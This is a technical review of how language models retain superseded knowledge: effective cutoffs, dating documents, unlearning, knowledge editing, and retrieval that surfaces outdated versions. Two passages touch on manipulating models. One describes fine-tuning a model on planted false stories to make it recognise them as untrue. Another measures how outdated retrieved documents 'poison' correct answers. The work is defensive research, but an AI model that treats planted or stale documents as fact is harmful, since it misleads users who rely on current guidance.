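RedPajama, an open model whose corpus included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for text resembling the 5,000 pages and paired each match with the closest monthly version of the page. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's corpus were from before 2023. Common Crawl, the public web archive from which most open corpora draw their pages, keeps collecting old copies that other sites host. Programs that delete duplicates miss many of them because the copies differ in spacing or footnote numbers. One version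 of the Falcon model had an effective cutoff around January 2020, although its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site.

By contrast, models trained on the Pile, an older open corpus, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the same date as the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The Pile includes that copy three times, and models of the same kind trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff. Repeating the current version can therefore outweigh old copies that nobody can find. The number of repetitions needed depends on the balance between old and new copies. In the drug example, each document with the new dose would have to appear more than nine times before the new dose became more likely than the old one.

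An effective cutoff describes the wording of whole pages, so it cannot show whether a model has stored a particular fact from 2022. It also applies only to the source it was estimated from. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that, over 13 models, the Wikipedia estimate differed from the stated cutoff by an average of 2.71 years, as one would expect if old copies of pages dominate. Other sources can end early for other reasons. The developers of OLMo 2 give December 2023 as its cutoff, but according to *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), texts from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee stop appearing in the model's main corpus after November 2022.

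### Finding a document's date

The easiest date to obtain for a web page is the day a crawler collected it. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) used crawl dates in *DatedGPT* to train twelve small models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, so that economists could test forecasts on a model that had not trained on the outcome. They point out that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. This is harmless for their purpose because the text can't be newer than its crawl date. *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of yearly models for scientific text, likewise dates each paper, patent or web page by the latest time it could have been produced.

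Assigning a document its latest possible date keeps future text out of an old model, but it also makes old text look recent, so superseded claims can appear current. Archive snapshots have the same weakness, since the first snapshot of a page shows only that the page existed by then.

Web addresses sometimes contain a year, as in "/2024/". *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge drawn largely from official American sources, tried to date the sources of 480 questions. The address gave a year for 86 (18 percent). For another 133, the researchers assigned a cautious date to the whole site. They could not date the remaining 261, more than half. News pages are easier to date because they usually state when they were published.

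Catalogues help date older material. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) dated books from 1750 to 1940 by combining Wikidata's author records, the catalogue of Project Gutenberg (a free library of old books) and a language model's estimate.

As a last resort, a developer can estimate a document's date from its text, since vocabulary, spelling and topics shift with time. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) traces the methods for this long-studied task from word statistics to neural networks. *Chronologic* (2026) uses a date predictor of this kind to judge whether a model's imitation of the past sounds authentic. The predictor's errors vary with a passage's period and length, so the researchers compare each passage only with real ones of similar date and length, and they don't score fragments shorter than a sentence. These precautions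 work for judging style, but a developer dating a single paragraph about a drug needs the right year.

Even a correct date belongs to the document rather than the claim, so it doesn't expose late repetitions of an old version.

### Training with dates attached

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) introduced the basic method of labeling training text with its year in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They hid names and dates in sentences from news articles published from 2010 to 2018, and trained Google's T5 model to fill them in. They trained one version with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each sentence and another without the prefix. They also trained a separate model for each year. They then tested the models on facts that change, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, and supplied the year to the models that could use it. The scores measure word overlap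 with the right answer, out of 100.

| Training | Total parameters | Facts from 2010–18 | Facts from 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year as a prefix | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix raised scores by only 1.5 to 2.4 points. The undated model did better on facts that held for many years and worse on those that lasted less than five, and its wrong answers were often whoever had been most prominent over the whole period. The gain shrank with articles from 2004 to 2018, perhaps because a model of that size had too many facts to memorise. Dates were more useful for later updates, because Dhingra and colleagues could add new articles with 30 times fewer training steps than retraining took, without losing the older facts.

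*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines the predictions of separate models, each trained on a two-year slice of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question has a date, the system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date. This cut errors caused by later information by up to 15 percent. It offers less protection against superseded claims, because every model contributes to answers about the present, including the one trained on text from 2013 and 2014.

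Strict date limits also have drawbacks. Yan and colleagues' twelve yearly models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 39.4 to 41.8 percent on general tests, with little difference between the 2013 and 2024 cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes an earlier series, acknowledges that such limits keep performance below that of ordinary models. Yan and colleagues also had to write new instruction data because existing sets contain later knowledge. They limited each question and answer to words from its source document and a fixed list of connecting words.

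Many documents have no reliable date, so it matters whether partial dating works. Zhao and Zhu trained some of their models on invented biographies, with the year on only half the records. Training in date order made later updates faster in these models too, and in models that received no years at all. Their results cover how quickly models learn updates, not whether a model trained on half-dated records answers questions about the present correctly.

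### Attaching a status label

A status label can go in front of a document's text, where Dhingra and colleagues put the year. The closest tested practice is to put a page's web address there. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) did this for most of training, then dropped the addresses near the end so that the model would also work on plain text. Models trained this way reached the same quality as models trained without addresses, with up to 33 percent less training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores and subject labels speed up training more than coarse ones.

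*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li on artificial data, in which marking the more credible text with a special token helped the model learn from it. It also cites a finding by Higuchi and colleagues that such labels help only when the prompt is long enough to reveal what kind of text it belongs to. A brief question about a drug dose may be too short for this. No published study appears to have trained a model from scratch with labels for retracted or superseded documents.

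### Why a written warning may not work

The obvious label is a sentence stating that the document is unreliable. Models understand such labels well in a prompt, but the labels may not have the same effect in training. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested this by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on false stories. In one set, about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Others described an invented dentist, 24 invented novelists and 50 other made-up subjects. After training, Penman asked the model about each story and counted the answers that treated it as untrue.

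| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories without a warning | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Stories with warnings before and after | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, planted by a named organisation | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

The models recognised the stories as untrue an average of about 9 percent of the time with the warnings and 15 percent without them, so the warnings did not help.

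Penman's alternative, Goggles, attaches nothing to the text and changes the training signal instead. The model learns through an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while its original weights stay fixed. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The model processes a story, and training computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each adapter weight to make the story's words more probable.
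2. At each place where the adapter acts, a small network takes in the signals entering the adapter, the gradient arriving there and the adapter's current output.
3. From these it computes a correction and adds it to the gradient.
4. The usual training procedure updates the adapter with the corrected gradient.

Afterwards the developer discards the small networks and keeps an ordinary adapter.

The small networks have to learn their corrections beforehand. Penman gave the original model a passage with an instruction that the content was fictional, and recorded its answers to questions about the passage. Penman asked a copy trained through Goggles the same questions without the passage or instruction. Penman adjusted the networks until the copy's answers came close to the recorded ones, using a second set of unrelated questions to keep its other answers unchanged. The training took about 40,000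 invented documents and 190 hours of computing on specialised chips, but the finished networks work on stories they have never processed.

Goggles raised the share of answers recognising the stories as untrue to about 91 percent. That figure seems to combine the two versions in the table, which average 88 and 95 percent. The second version taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the stories as a test. General test scores stayed the same within the margin of error. Another method, in which the instructed model guides training directly, did at least as well on the Sheeran and dentist stories, but it needs a new set of questions for each subject.

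The written warnings may have failed partly because of how the experiment was designed. A model learns to use a label when the label helps it predict the text, a rule that Zhao and Zhu derived for year labels. Every Sheeran document made the same claim and carried a warning, so the warning didn't help predict the claim. In the drug example, a label would separate documents with the old dose from those with the new one, so training would reward the model for using it. The experiments in which Krasheninnikov and colleagues marked reliable and unreliable statements with random strings also suggest that models learn to use labels that help prediction. Labels might therefore work better for revised guidelines than for retracted papers, whose claims other documents often don't contradict, but nobody has tested this.

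Penman's results concern fiction and fine-tuning, not retraction and training from scratch. A made-up story is false throughout, whereas a retracted paper usually contains sound background, and a replaced guideline was once the right advice. Goggles would need to be prepared again for a message such as "in force until 2022". It also stopped working when the adapter learned more slowly than during preparation, and Penman tested it only on adapters for one model of 8 billion parameters. A developer would still have to decide which documents to pass through it, and for retracted papers would need the same registers that a filter relies on.

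## Editing or unlearning superseded claims

Dates and labels help only with text that a model has yet to train on. If a trained model already holds a superseded claim, its developer can still change the weights in one of two ways. Knowledge editing trains the model to give a chosen new answer. Unlearning trains it to stop giving the old answer and leaves open what it gives instead. For a prompt x, such as a half-written line of code:

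editing raises P(new answer | x)

unlearning lowers P(old answer | x)

Liu and colleagues prefer unlearning to editing for code, because several functions can often complete the same line and a developer has no reason to make the model use a particular one. But a revised drug dose has one right answer, and unlearning the old dose does not teach the model the new one.

### What an unlearning method optimises

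Ordinary training makes the next token more probable. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the reverse on a forget set, the examples that the model should no longer reproduce. On its own it has no stopping point, because a log-probability can fall without limit, and the weights keep moving until the model's other abilities suffer. Gradient difference adds a second term to hold those abilities in place. It minimises

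average of log p(answer | question) over the forget set + λ × average of −log p(answer | question) over the retain set

The first term falls as the forget-set answers become less probable. The second term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, the examples that the method should leave intact.

Negative preference optimisation changes the first term. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the new model for giving a forget-set answer as much probability as the copy does. The push to lower the probability weakens as it falls further below the copy's. With Liu and colleagues' setting, the push has about 18 percent of its initial strength once an answer is a tenth as probable as before. This makes the method gentler than gradient ascent, and developers often add a retain-set term to it.

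### Claims from retracted papers

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, published in August 2026, introduced a benchmark called SciUnlearn. Its claims come from computer science papers, medical papers, and 91 papers that journals later retracted, all in the Dolma corpus. OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted 141 claims from the retracted papers and wrote eight questions about each: two multiple-choice, two true-or-false, two fill-in-the-blank, and two that ask whether a given reason explains a given assertion. The researchers kept a question only if OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, already answered it well.

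They then divided the questions into two sets that cover the same claims in different words. A model unlearns one set and is tested on both. Two more groups of questions check for damage, one on related papers that the retracted papers cite and the other on background details from the retracted papers themselves. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers, with general knowledge measured by MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The runs with negative preference optimisation (NPO) include a retain set.

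| Model | Method | Set unlearned | Set 1 | Set 2 | Cited papers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | None | – | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Gradient difference | 1 | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Gradient difference | 2 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 68.3 | 56.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | NPO | 1 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | NPO | 2 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 58.4 |
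| Llama 3 8B | None | – | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient difference | 1 | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient difference | 2 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 87.0 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | NPO | 1 | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | NPO | 2 | 44.4 | 1.8 | 80.8 | 56.4 |

Unlearning set 1 by gradient difference lowered OLMo's accuracy on those questions from 88 to 45 percent, but its accuracy on set 2 fell only from 85 to 78 percent. Both sets cover the same claims, so the model would have failed both if the training had removed the claims. The training had mostly weakened the link between particular questions and their answers. The loss also rose much more on set 1 than on set 2. The increase of 3.53 on set 1 divides the probability of an answer by about 34, while the increase of 0.15 on set 2 lowers the probability by about 14 percent.

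Unlearning set 2 did affect set 1, where accuracy fell from 88 to 55 percent. But accuracy on the cited papers also fell, from 87 to 68 percent, so part of the drop on set 1 looks like general damage. The settings may explain why the runs on the two sets had different results. For gradient difference, the retain set had three times the weight of the forget set in the runs on set 1, but only 1.25 times in the runs on set 2.

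On Llama, negative preference optimisation suppressed both sets but lowered general knowledge scores by 8 to 14 points. Forgetting would not explain its lowest score, 1.8 percent, because someone who knew nothing about the papers would still guess about half of the true-or-false questions correctly. A model that gets almost everything wrong has either learned to avoid the right answer or stopped answering in the expected form.

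In examples from the computer-science papers, models assert the opposite of the claim they were meant to forget. After each of five unlearning methods, OLMo answered "False" when asked to judge a correct statement about the vibration frequencies of a bridge, and the researchers counted this as successful forgetting. If the claim came from a retracted paper, that answer would be a new unsupported statement, because a retraction does not show that the opposite is true.

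A model can answer some of the benchmark's questions by general reasoning, without having stored the claim from the paper in question. The researchers checked this by comparing their Dolma questions with questions on papers from 2025, to which OLMo gave far lower probabilities. But they had selected the Dolma questions partly because OLMo could answer them, so some of that gap may come from the selection. Their paper describes the runs in the table once as changing all the weights and once as training a small adapter.

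### Unlearning deprecated functions

Unlearning worked better on code. In 2026, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, MUDAPIBench, from the 145 pairs of old and new Python functions in the earlier study of deprecated calls. A model completed each piece of code five times, and the code entered the benchmark only if at least one completion used the deprecated function. This left more than 7,000 cases across three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers used half of each function's cases for unlearning and held back the rest.

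For each piece of code, the retain set contains the model's own most frequent completion that doesn't use the deprecated function. Gradient difference therefore makes the deprecated completion less likely and this one more likely for the same prompt, without anyone choosing a replacement in advance.

The table gives results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on the held-back code. "Other functions kept" is the share of previously used functions, excluding the old-new pair, that the model still used in five new completions. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems. AdaLoRA-L, in the last row, is an editing method included for comparison.

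| Method | Old function | New function | Other functions kept | HumanEval solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 20.0% | – | 51.8% |
| Gradient difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 33.9% | 51.2% |
| NPO | 12.9% | 28.1% | 34.9% | 53.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.0% | 4.0% | 19.7% | 42.7% |
| Training on random labels | 0.1% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.7% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 4.3% |

Gradient difference gave the best balance. Over the three models, it cut the old function from 31 percent of completions to under 4 percent and kept HumanEval scores within a point of where they started. Training on random labels removed the deprecated functions completely but also removed almost everything else. The figures for other functions are harder to interpret because two batches of five random completions from an unchanged model would also differ, and Liu and colleagues give no baseline for that difference.

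Here the forgetting carried over to new code, whereas in SciUnlearn it mostly failed to carry over to new questions. One likely reason is that the Qwen model had more examples. It had about 38 pieces of code for each function, while the percentages for the retracted papers are consistent with 390 questions in each set, fewer than three per claim. SciUnlearn also found that more paraphrases made forgetting stronger. Another reason is that a function has the same name in every program, so suppressing a short string of tokens is enough, while a scientific claim can be worded in many ways.

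Functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff were much harder to suppress. After unlearning with gradient difference, StarCoder2 still wrote them in 16.0 percent of completions, compared with 3.5 percent for functions deprecated earlier. For DeepSeek-Coder the figures were 12.2 and 1.7 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training code had presented the later group only as good practice. The comparison covers only three such functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder. Results also varied by library, with SciPy functions far harder to unlearn than TensorFlow ones. If the pattern holds, unlearning works least well on recent changes, which are the ones developers most need to make after training.

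### Editing in the replacement

*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* tried ten editing methods on the same pairs of functions. Several were developed to edit facts, such as who holds an office, and these did badly. ROME and MEMIT, two of the best known, produced the new function in less than 7 percent of the edited prompts. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and code has no obvious subject.

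The best of the ten was AdaLoRA, an adapter that gives more of its trainable weights to the layers that need them. The edited models wrote the new function in 98 to 99 percent of cases, but they made the same unrelated calls as before in only 49 to 55 percent. The researchers therefore designed AdaLoRA-L, which edits fewer layers:

1. For each prompt, compute the loss on the new function's name and the gradient of that loss for every editable weight.
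2. Score each layer by the average of its squared gradients, so that a high score marks a layer whose weights strongly affect whether the model writes the new name.
3. Average the scores over all prompts that need the same function.
4. Freeze the layers that score high for every function, on the assumption that they hold general knowledge.
5. Edit only the layers that score high for the function in question.

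With this change, 80 to 88 percent of unrelated calls stayed the same. AdaLoRA-L wrote the whole line correctly for 64 to 92 percent of the edited prompts, compared with 13 to 23 percent for ReplaceAPI, which inserts the new name after the model has written the old one. This comparison favours AdaLoRA-L because it had trained on those lines. On other code that needed the same function, AdaLoRA-L got the whole line right 10 to 21 percent of the time and ReplaceAPI 14 to 23 percent.

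The two studies report very different side effects. In the AdaLoRA-L paper, HumanEval scores barely changed after editing, falling from 46.9 to 46.3 percent for Qwen and shifting by similarly small amounts for the other two models. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, AdaLoRA-L took Qwen from 51.8 to 4.3 percent and DeepSeek-Coder from 57.3 percent to zero. Three researchers worked on both papers, so a rival team's bias cannot explain the gap. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to repeatedly pushing a model towards fixed replacements. The AdaLoRA-L paper reports resource use per edit, which suggests that its experiments applied edits one at a time. A developer updating a real model would need to apply all the edits together.

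### Training on contrasts between old and new guidance

Huang and colleagues' August 2026 work on cancer guidelines falls between editing and ordinary training. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on material that places the new answer beside the answer the model would otherwise give. To build this material, they took current recommendations from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, and asked the model whether each was correct. When it rejected one, they recorded its alternative and its explanation of the clinical difference. The "old" answers are therefore the model's own alternatives. Some come from earlier guidelines, but others may never have been recommended by anyone.

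The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn the contrasts into training questions in four formats: short answer, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank, and extended matching, in which several patient cases share one pool of possible answers. In extended matching, the right answer for one patient is a wrong option for another, so the model has to notice the detail that distinguishes them. All four formats drew on the same 2,530 patient cases and were about the same length. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,992 cancer cases to be staged under current rules, and on HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians' real questions.

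| Update to Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Multiple choice | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| RECIPE (editing) | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

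Extended matching improved cancer staging by 7 points and slightly improved the general score. The editing methods cut the general score by more than half, and AlphaEdit barely improved staging. RECIPE nearly matched the best format on staging but gave correct reasoning less often than the unedited model.

Contrasts produced a modest gain, and the study did not test whether an updated model could still stage a cancer under the earlier rules. Every updated model scored below the original on the outdated lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE. A drop is the desired result, but a model can score lower on an outdated answer key either by giving the current answer or by making a different mistake.

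### Keeping the old answer for the old date

If a model holds both the old and new versions of a fact, a date in the question can elicit either one, but careless editing removes this ability. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes a model that was taught successive changes in who is the world's richest person using an editing method called WISE. Afterwards, the model gave the latest name whatever date the question mentioned. *History Matters* (2023) had already defined a harder goal, in which each fact has a start and an end, and an edit adds an entry to a timeline while leaving the earlier entry true for its own period.

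Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, explain why standard methods struggle with this. Methods such as ROME store a fact by changing the feed-forward part of one or more early layers, at the last token of the subject's name. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the activations at that point hardly depend on the year in the question. If k_new and k_old are the inputs for the two years and ΔW is the change to the weights, then

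‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖k_new − k_old‖

When the two inputs are almost equal, the edit makes almost the same change for both years. This is a serious practical obstacle, but the researchers' term for it, a geometric limit, is a little strong. They measured a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, which allows two inputs of equal length to differ by up to about a quarter of that length.

Their method, PRISM Edit, accepts that the edited layers cannot tell the years apart and leaves that to later layers. It writes a single vector for the subject and chooses it so that the rest of the model reads off different answers under different dates. For one old and one new answer, it minimises

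loss(new answer, late date) + 2 × loss(old answer, early date) + 2 × loss(new answer, no date) + a penalty for disturbing other behaviour

The third term matters because most questions don't include a date. In a trial on 100 records, versions with the term answered undated questions correctly 69 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 45 percent for versions without it.

The main test used 1,000 records from TimeConflict, a collection of 22,708 changes that the researchers drew from Wikidata, all with a new answer that took effect in 2023 or later. The table gives the share of correct answers after each method's edits.

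| Method | Late date | Early date | No date | Both dated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.8% | 11.4% | 10.7% | 4.0% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 11.9% | 13.4% | 14.9% | 4.0% |
| METO | 30.5% | 39.7% | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 34.1% | 19.4% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 37.4% |

PRISM Edit nearly doubled the best previous result, but it still failed on at least one of the two dates for most records. The unedited model knew the old answer in only 15.7 percent of cases, so the method was mostly adding the old answer along with the new one. The experiment shows that one edit can install a short history, but it provides less evidence about whether editing protects a history the model already has. It also used only years and at most two answers per fact, while some guidelines have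 gone through many versions.

### Questions that depend on the edited fact

Editing one fact in a model should also change its answers to questions that depend on that fact. If an edit replaces Nicolas Sarkozy with François Hollande as France's head of state, the model should also change its answer about where the head of state was born. RippleEdits, a test used in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), has six criteria for judging an edit. Four check whether it carries over to logical consequences, two kinds of two-step question, and other names for the same subject. The other two check whether it preserves what should stay the same, such as unrelated facts about the subject.

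Editing a fact in a model often fails to change its answers to other questions that depend on that fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) separates two kinds of two-step question. When the edited fact is the last step, the model only has to produce the text it trained on, and plain fine-tuning got 81 to 89 percent right. When the edited fact comes first, the model has to use it to look up something else, and fine-tuning and an editing method called CaKE each got only about 30 percent right. In a common benchmark, 241 of the 300 two-step cases for one model had the edited fact last, so an average over all of them hides most of the failure. The paper proposes a method, LEGIBLE, that did better on questions where the edited fact comes first than the unedited model did with its original facts.

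Edited models can fail two-step questions partly because of where the edit is stored. ROME writes each fact into a single layer, and a model may not work out the intermediate name until a later layer, too late to use the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing the fact into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a 96 percent improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 16 to 32 percent.

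Another approach edits neighbouring facts together. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), this beat the best competing method by 6 percent on two-step questions and by 16 percent on four-step ones. The measure was lenient because a model passed if it rated the new answer above the old one, even if it would have generated neither.

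### Why forgetting is the wrong aim for a retraction

Someone who asks about the codeine report needs to know that *The Lancet* retracted it, and why. A model that had unlearned the report could not explain the retraction or recognise the claim in an old review, just as if the report had been filtered out of its training data. Successful unlearning would deliberately put a model in much the same position as GPT-4o mini, which gave high grades to retracted papers without mentioning their status.

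The best argument for unlearning is that it could stop a model from repeating a false claim unprompted, for instance in advice to a nursing mother. This would be useful even if the model didn't explain what was wrong with the claim. But the model would have to forget the claim however a question was phrased, and the only runs in SciUnlearn that suppressed both sets of questions to very low levels also damaged the model's general knowledge. Unlearning also puts the model's knowledge of sound work on the same subject at risk. In several runs, accuracy on the papers that the retracted ones cite fell by 15 to 20 points.

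Unlearning suits deprecated functions better, because other functions can replace them and few users want to hear about the old ones. It can still go too far, because some projects need the old functions. Neither study of deprecated functions tested whether a changed model could write them when the prompt asked for code for an old release.

Editing comes closer to what a retraction requires, since the new answer could give the paper's status. None of these studies tried such an edit. The two-step results suggest that a model could learn to answer "Has *The Lancet* retracted this report?" and still repeat the claim when asked about codeine and breastfeeding, because catching the error would require connecting the claim to the paper and the paper to its new status.

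When a guideline is replaced or an office-holder changes, a system needs to keep both the old and new information, with their dates. A database can do this by marking the old row as no longer valid, as in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), where "Facts are retired, not deleted". Among methods that change a model's weights, PRISM Edit comes closest to this, but it got both dates right for little more than a third of the facts.

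## Supplying the current status when the model answers

A developer can also give the model current documents along with each question, without changing the training data or the weights. This costs less than retraining and can reflect a change announced yesterday. It works only if the model receives the current version and applies it.

### Where the old version gets in

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long they have to return a product. The shop used to allow 30 days and now allows 60. A typical retrieval system handles the question in four steps:

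1. Beforehand, a program cuts the shop's documents into passages and stores each one in an index with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It computes an embedding for the question and ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to it.
3. It puts the top five or ten passages into the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer from them.

The index holds both the old and new versions of a policy unless someone deletes the old one, and nobody can delete every old copy from the web. Ranking by similarity can't separate the two versions. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a rule changes from 30 to 60 days, both versions are almost equally similar to the question.

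Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured in *HoH* how often a search returns outdated information. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and built a search engine over the old and new versions of each page. When the search engine ignored dates, its top five results included the current version for 87 percent of questions and an outdated one for 88 percent. Penalizing older pages lowered the share of questions with an outdated version to 50 percent, but also lowered the share with the current version to 70 percent, presumably because a newer, irrelevant page could then outrank an older one that was still correct.

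A search may also miss the document that announces the change. A corrigendum that replaces "tall craft" with "all craft" shares few words with a question about which boats a rule covers, so a search may not find it. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,050 questions about Bangladesh's customs rules, which officials amend often. The models received either the complete source documents or at most ten clauses found by a search. GPT-5.2 answered about 87 percent of questions about a single rule correctly either way. When it had to put several undated rules in order, it got 66 percent right with the complete documents and 31 percent with the search results, because the search missed parts of the history.

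A system can avoid some of this by storing which version replaced which. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites one such system, VersionRAG, which correctly answered 90 percent of a set of questions about versioned documents, compared with 58 percent for ordinary retrieval. To measure such gains properly, a test has to distinguish finding nothing from finding an old version. *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that store facts as they receive them, counts these two failures separately.

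### What one outdated passage does to an answer

When a prompt contains both the current and the outdated version, the model has to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues tested three models, first with the current passage and two others on the same topic that didn't contain the answer, then with one outdated passage added. An answer scored 1 if it was right, 0 if it was some form of "I don't know", and −1 if it was wrong. The table gives the average score out of 100.

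| Model | No outdated passage | Outdated passage added, most relevant first | Newest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 66.2 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 49.1 | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1 | 33.8 | 4.9 | 48.3 |

Every passage carried the date of its last change, and the prompt gave the current date and told the model to prefer recent information. The models still lost 23 to 39 points when the passages were sorted by relevance. Sorting by date helped the largest model when the newest passage came first and the smallest model when it came last, so no single order suits every model. The test is hard because the old passages were earlier versions of the same article, which look more like the current page than outdated text from elsewhere would.

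An outdated document can also turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They counted an answer as poisoned if the model got it right with no document and wrong with an outdated one. When a neutral heading gave only the document's year, outdated documents poisoned 30 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's correct medical answers and 37 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. Outdated documents poisoned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers, probably under the same instruction. In a check on six open models, current documents never turned a correct medical answer into a wrong one.

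The neutral figures better reflect ordinary use, because when the instruction was added, a model that followed the outdated document was doing what it was told. The documents were also single sentences, without the context a real guideline would supply.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested what would make a model stop relying on old evidence. They took 50 reversals and changed only the date of the question, so that the same old evidence was in force in one prompt and superseded in the other. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47 cases, respectively. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved much less. This agrees with Gracia's side-by-side test, in which larger models chose the corrected passage almost every time once it carried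 a label. With only a publication date, a model has to work out whether a document still holds, and even large models mostly failed to do so.

Ranking documents by recency as well as relevance brought a smaller gain, cutting poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points on sets of one current and two outdated documents. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top.

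The user's question may also contain the old version. Sobhani and colleagues put a false statement about the applicable rule into 116 questions. Even with the complete official documents in the prompt, no model answered more than 28 percent of them correctly. The marking was strict, since an answer with the wrong date could score zero.

### New guidance that models apply only in part

ChronoEvo, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues published in October 2026, gives the model the right evidence so that it doesn't have to search for it. They started from the 3,411 guideline sequences that Guan and colleagues assembled. GPT-5 picked out guidelines that directly revised an earlier one, listed the recommendations that had changed, and checked each change against both texts. This left 1,709 changes from 308 revisions, in twelve categories ranging from new recommendations (541) to replacements (73).

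For each change, a model received the old recommendation with its year and supporting passages from the new guideline with theirs, and had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then marked the answer on three yes-or-no questions:

- Recognition: does the answer reflect the direction or meaning of the change?
- Clinical correctness: is it consistent with the current recommendation?
- Full incorporation: does it include every clinically important part of the change, such as the patients, thresholds, doses and strength of the advice?

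An invented example shows how the scores can differ. A guideline used to recommend 20 mg of a drug a day for all adults. The new one recommends 10 mg, or 5 mg for patients with kidney disease, and a blood test after three months.

| Model's answer | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg a day for all adults | No | No | No |
| 10 mg a day for all adults | Yes | No | No |
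| 10 mg a day, or 5 mg with kidney disease | Yes | Arguably | No |
| The same doses, with a blood test after three months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All 14 models recognised far more changes than they fully incorporated. The table shows seven of the models, with the gap between the two scores in percentage points.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
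| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 21.3 |
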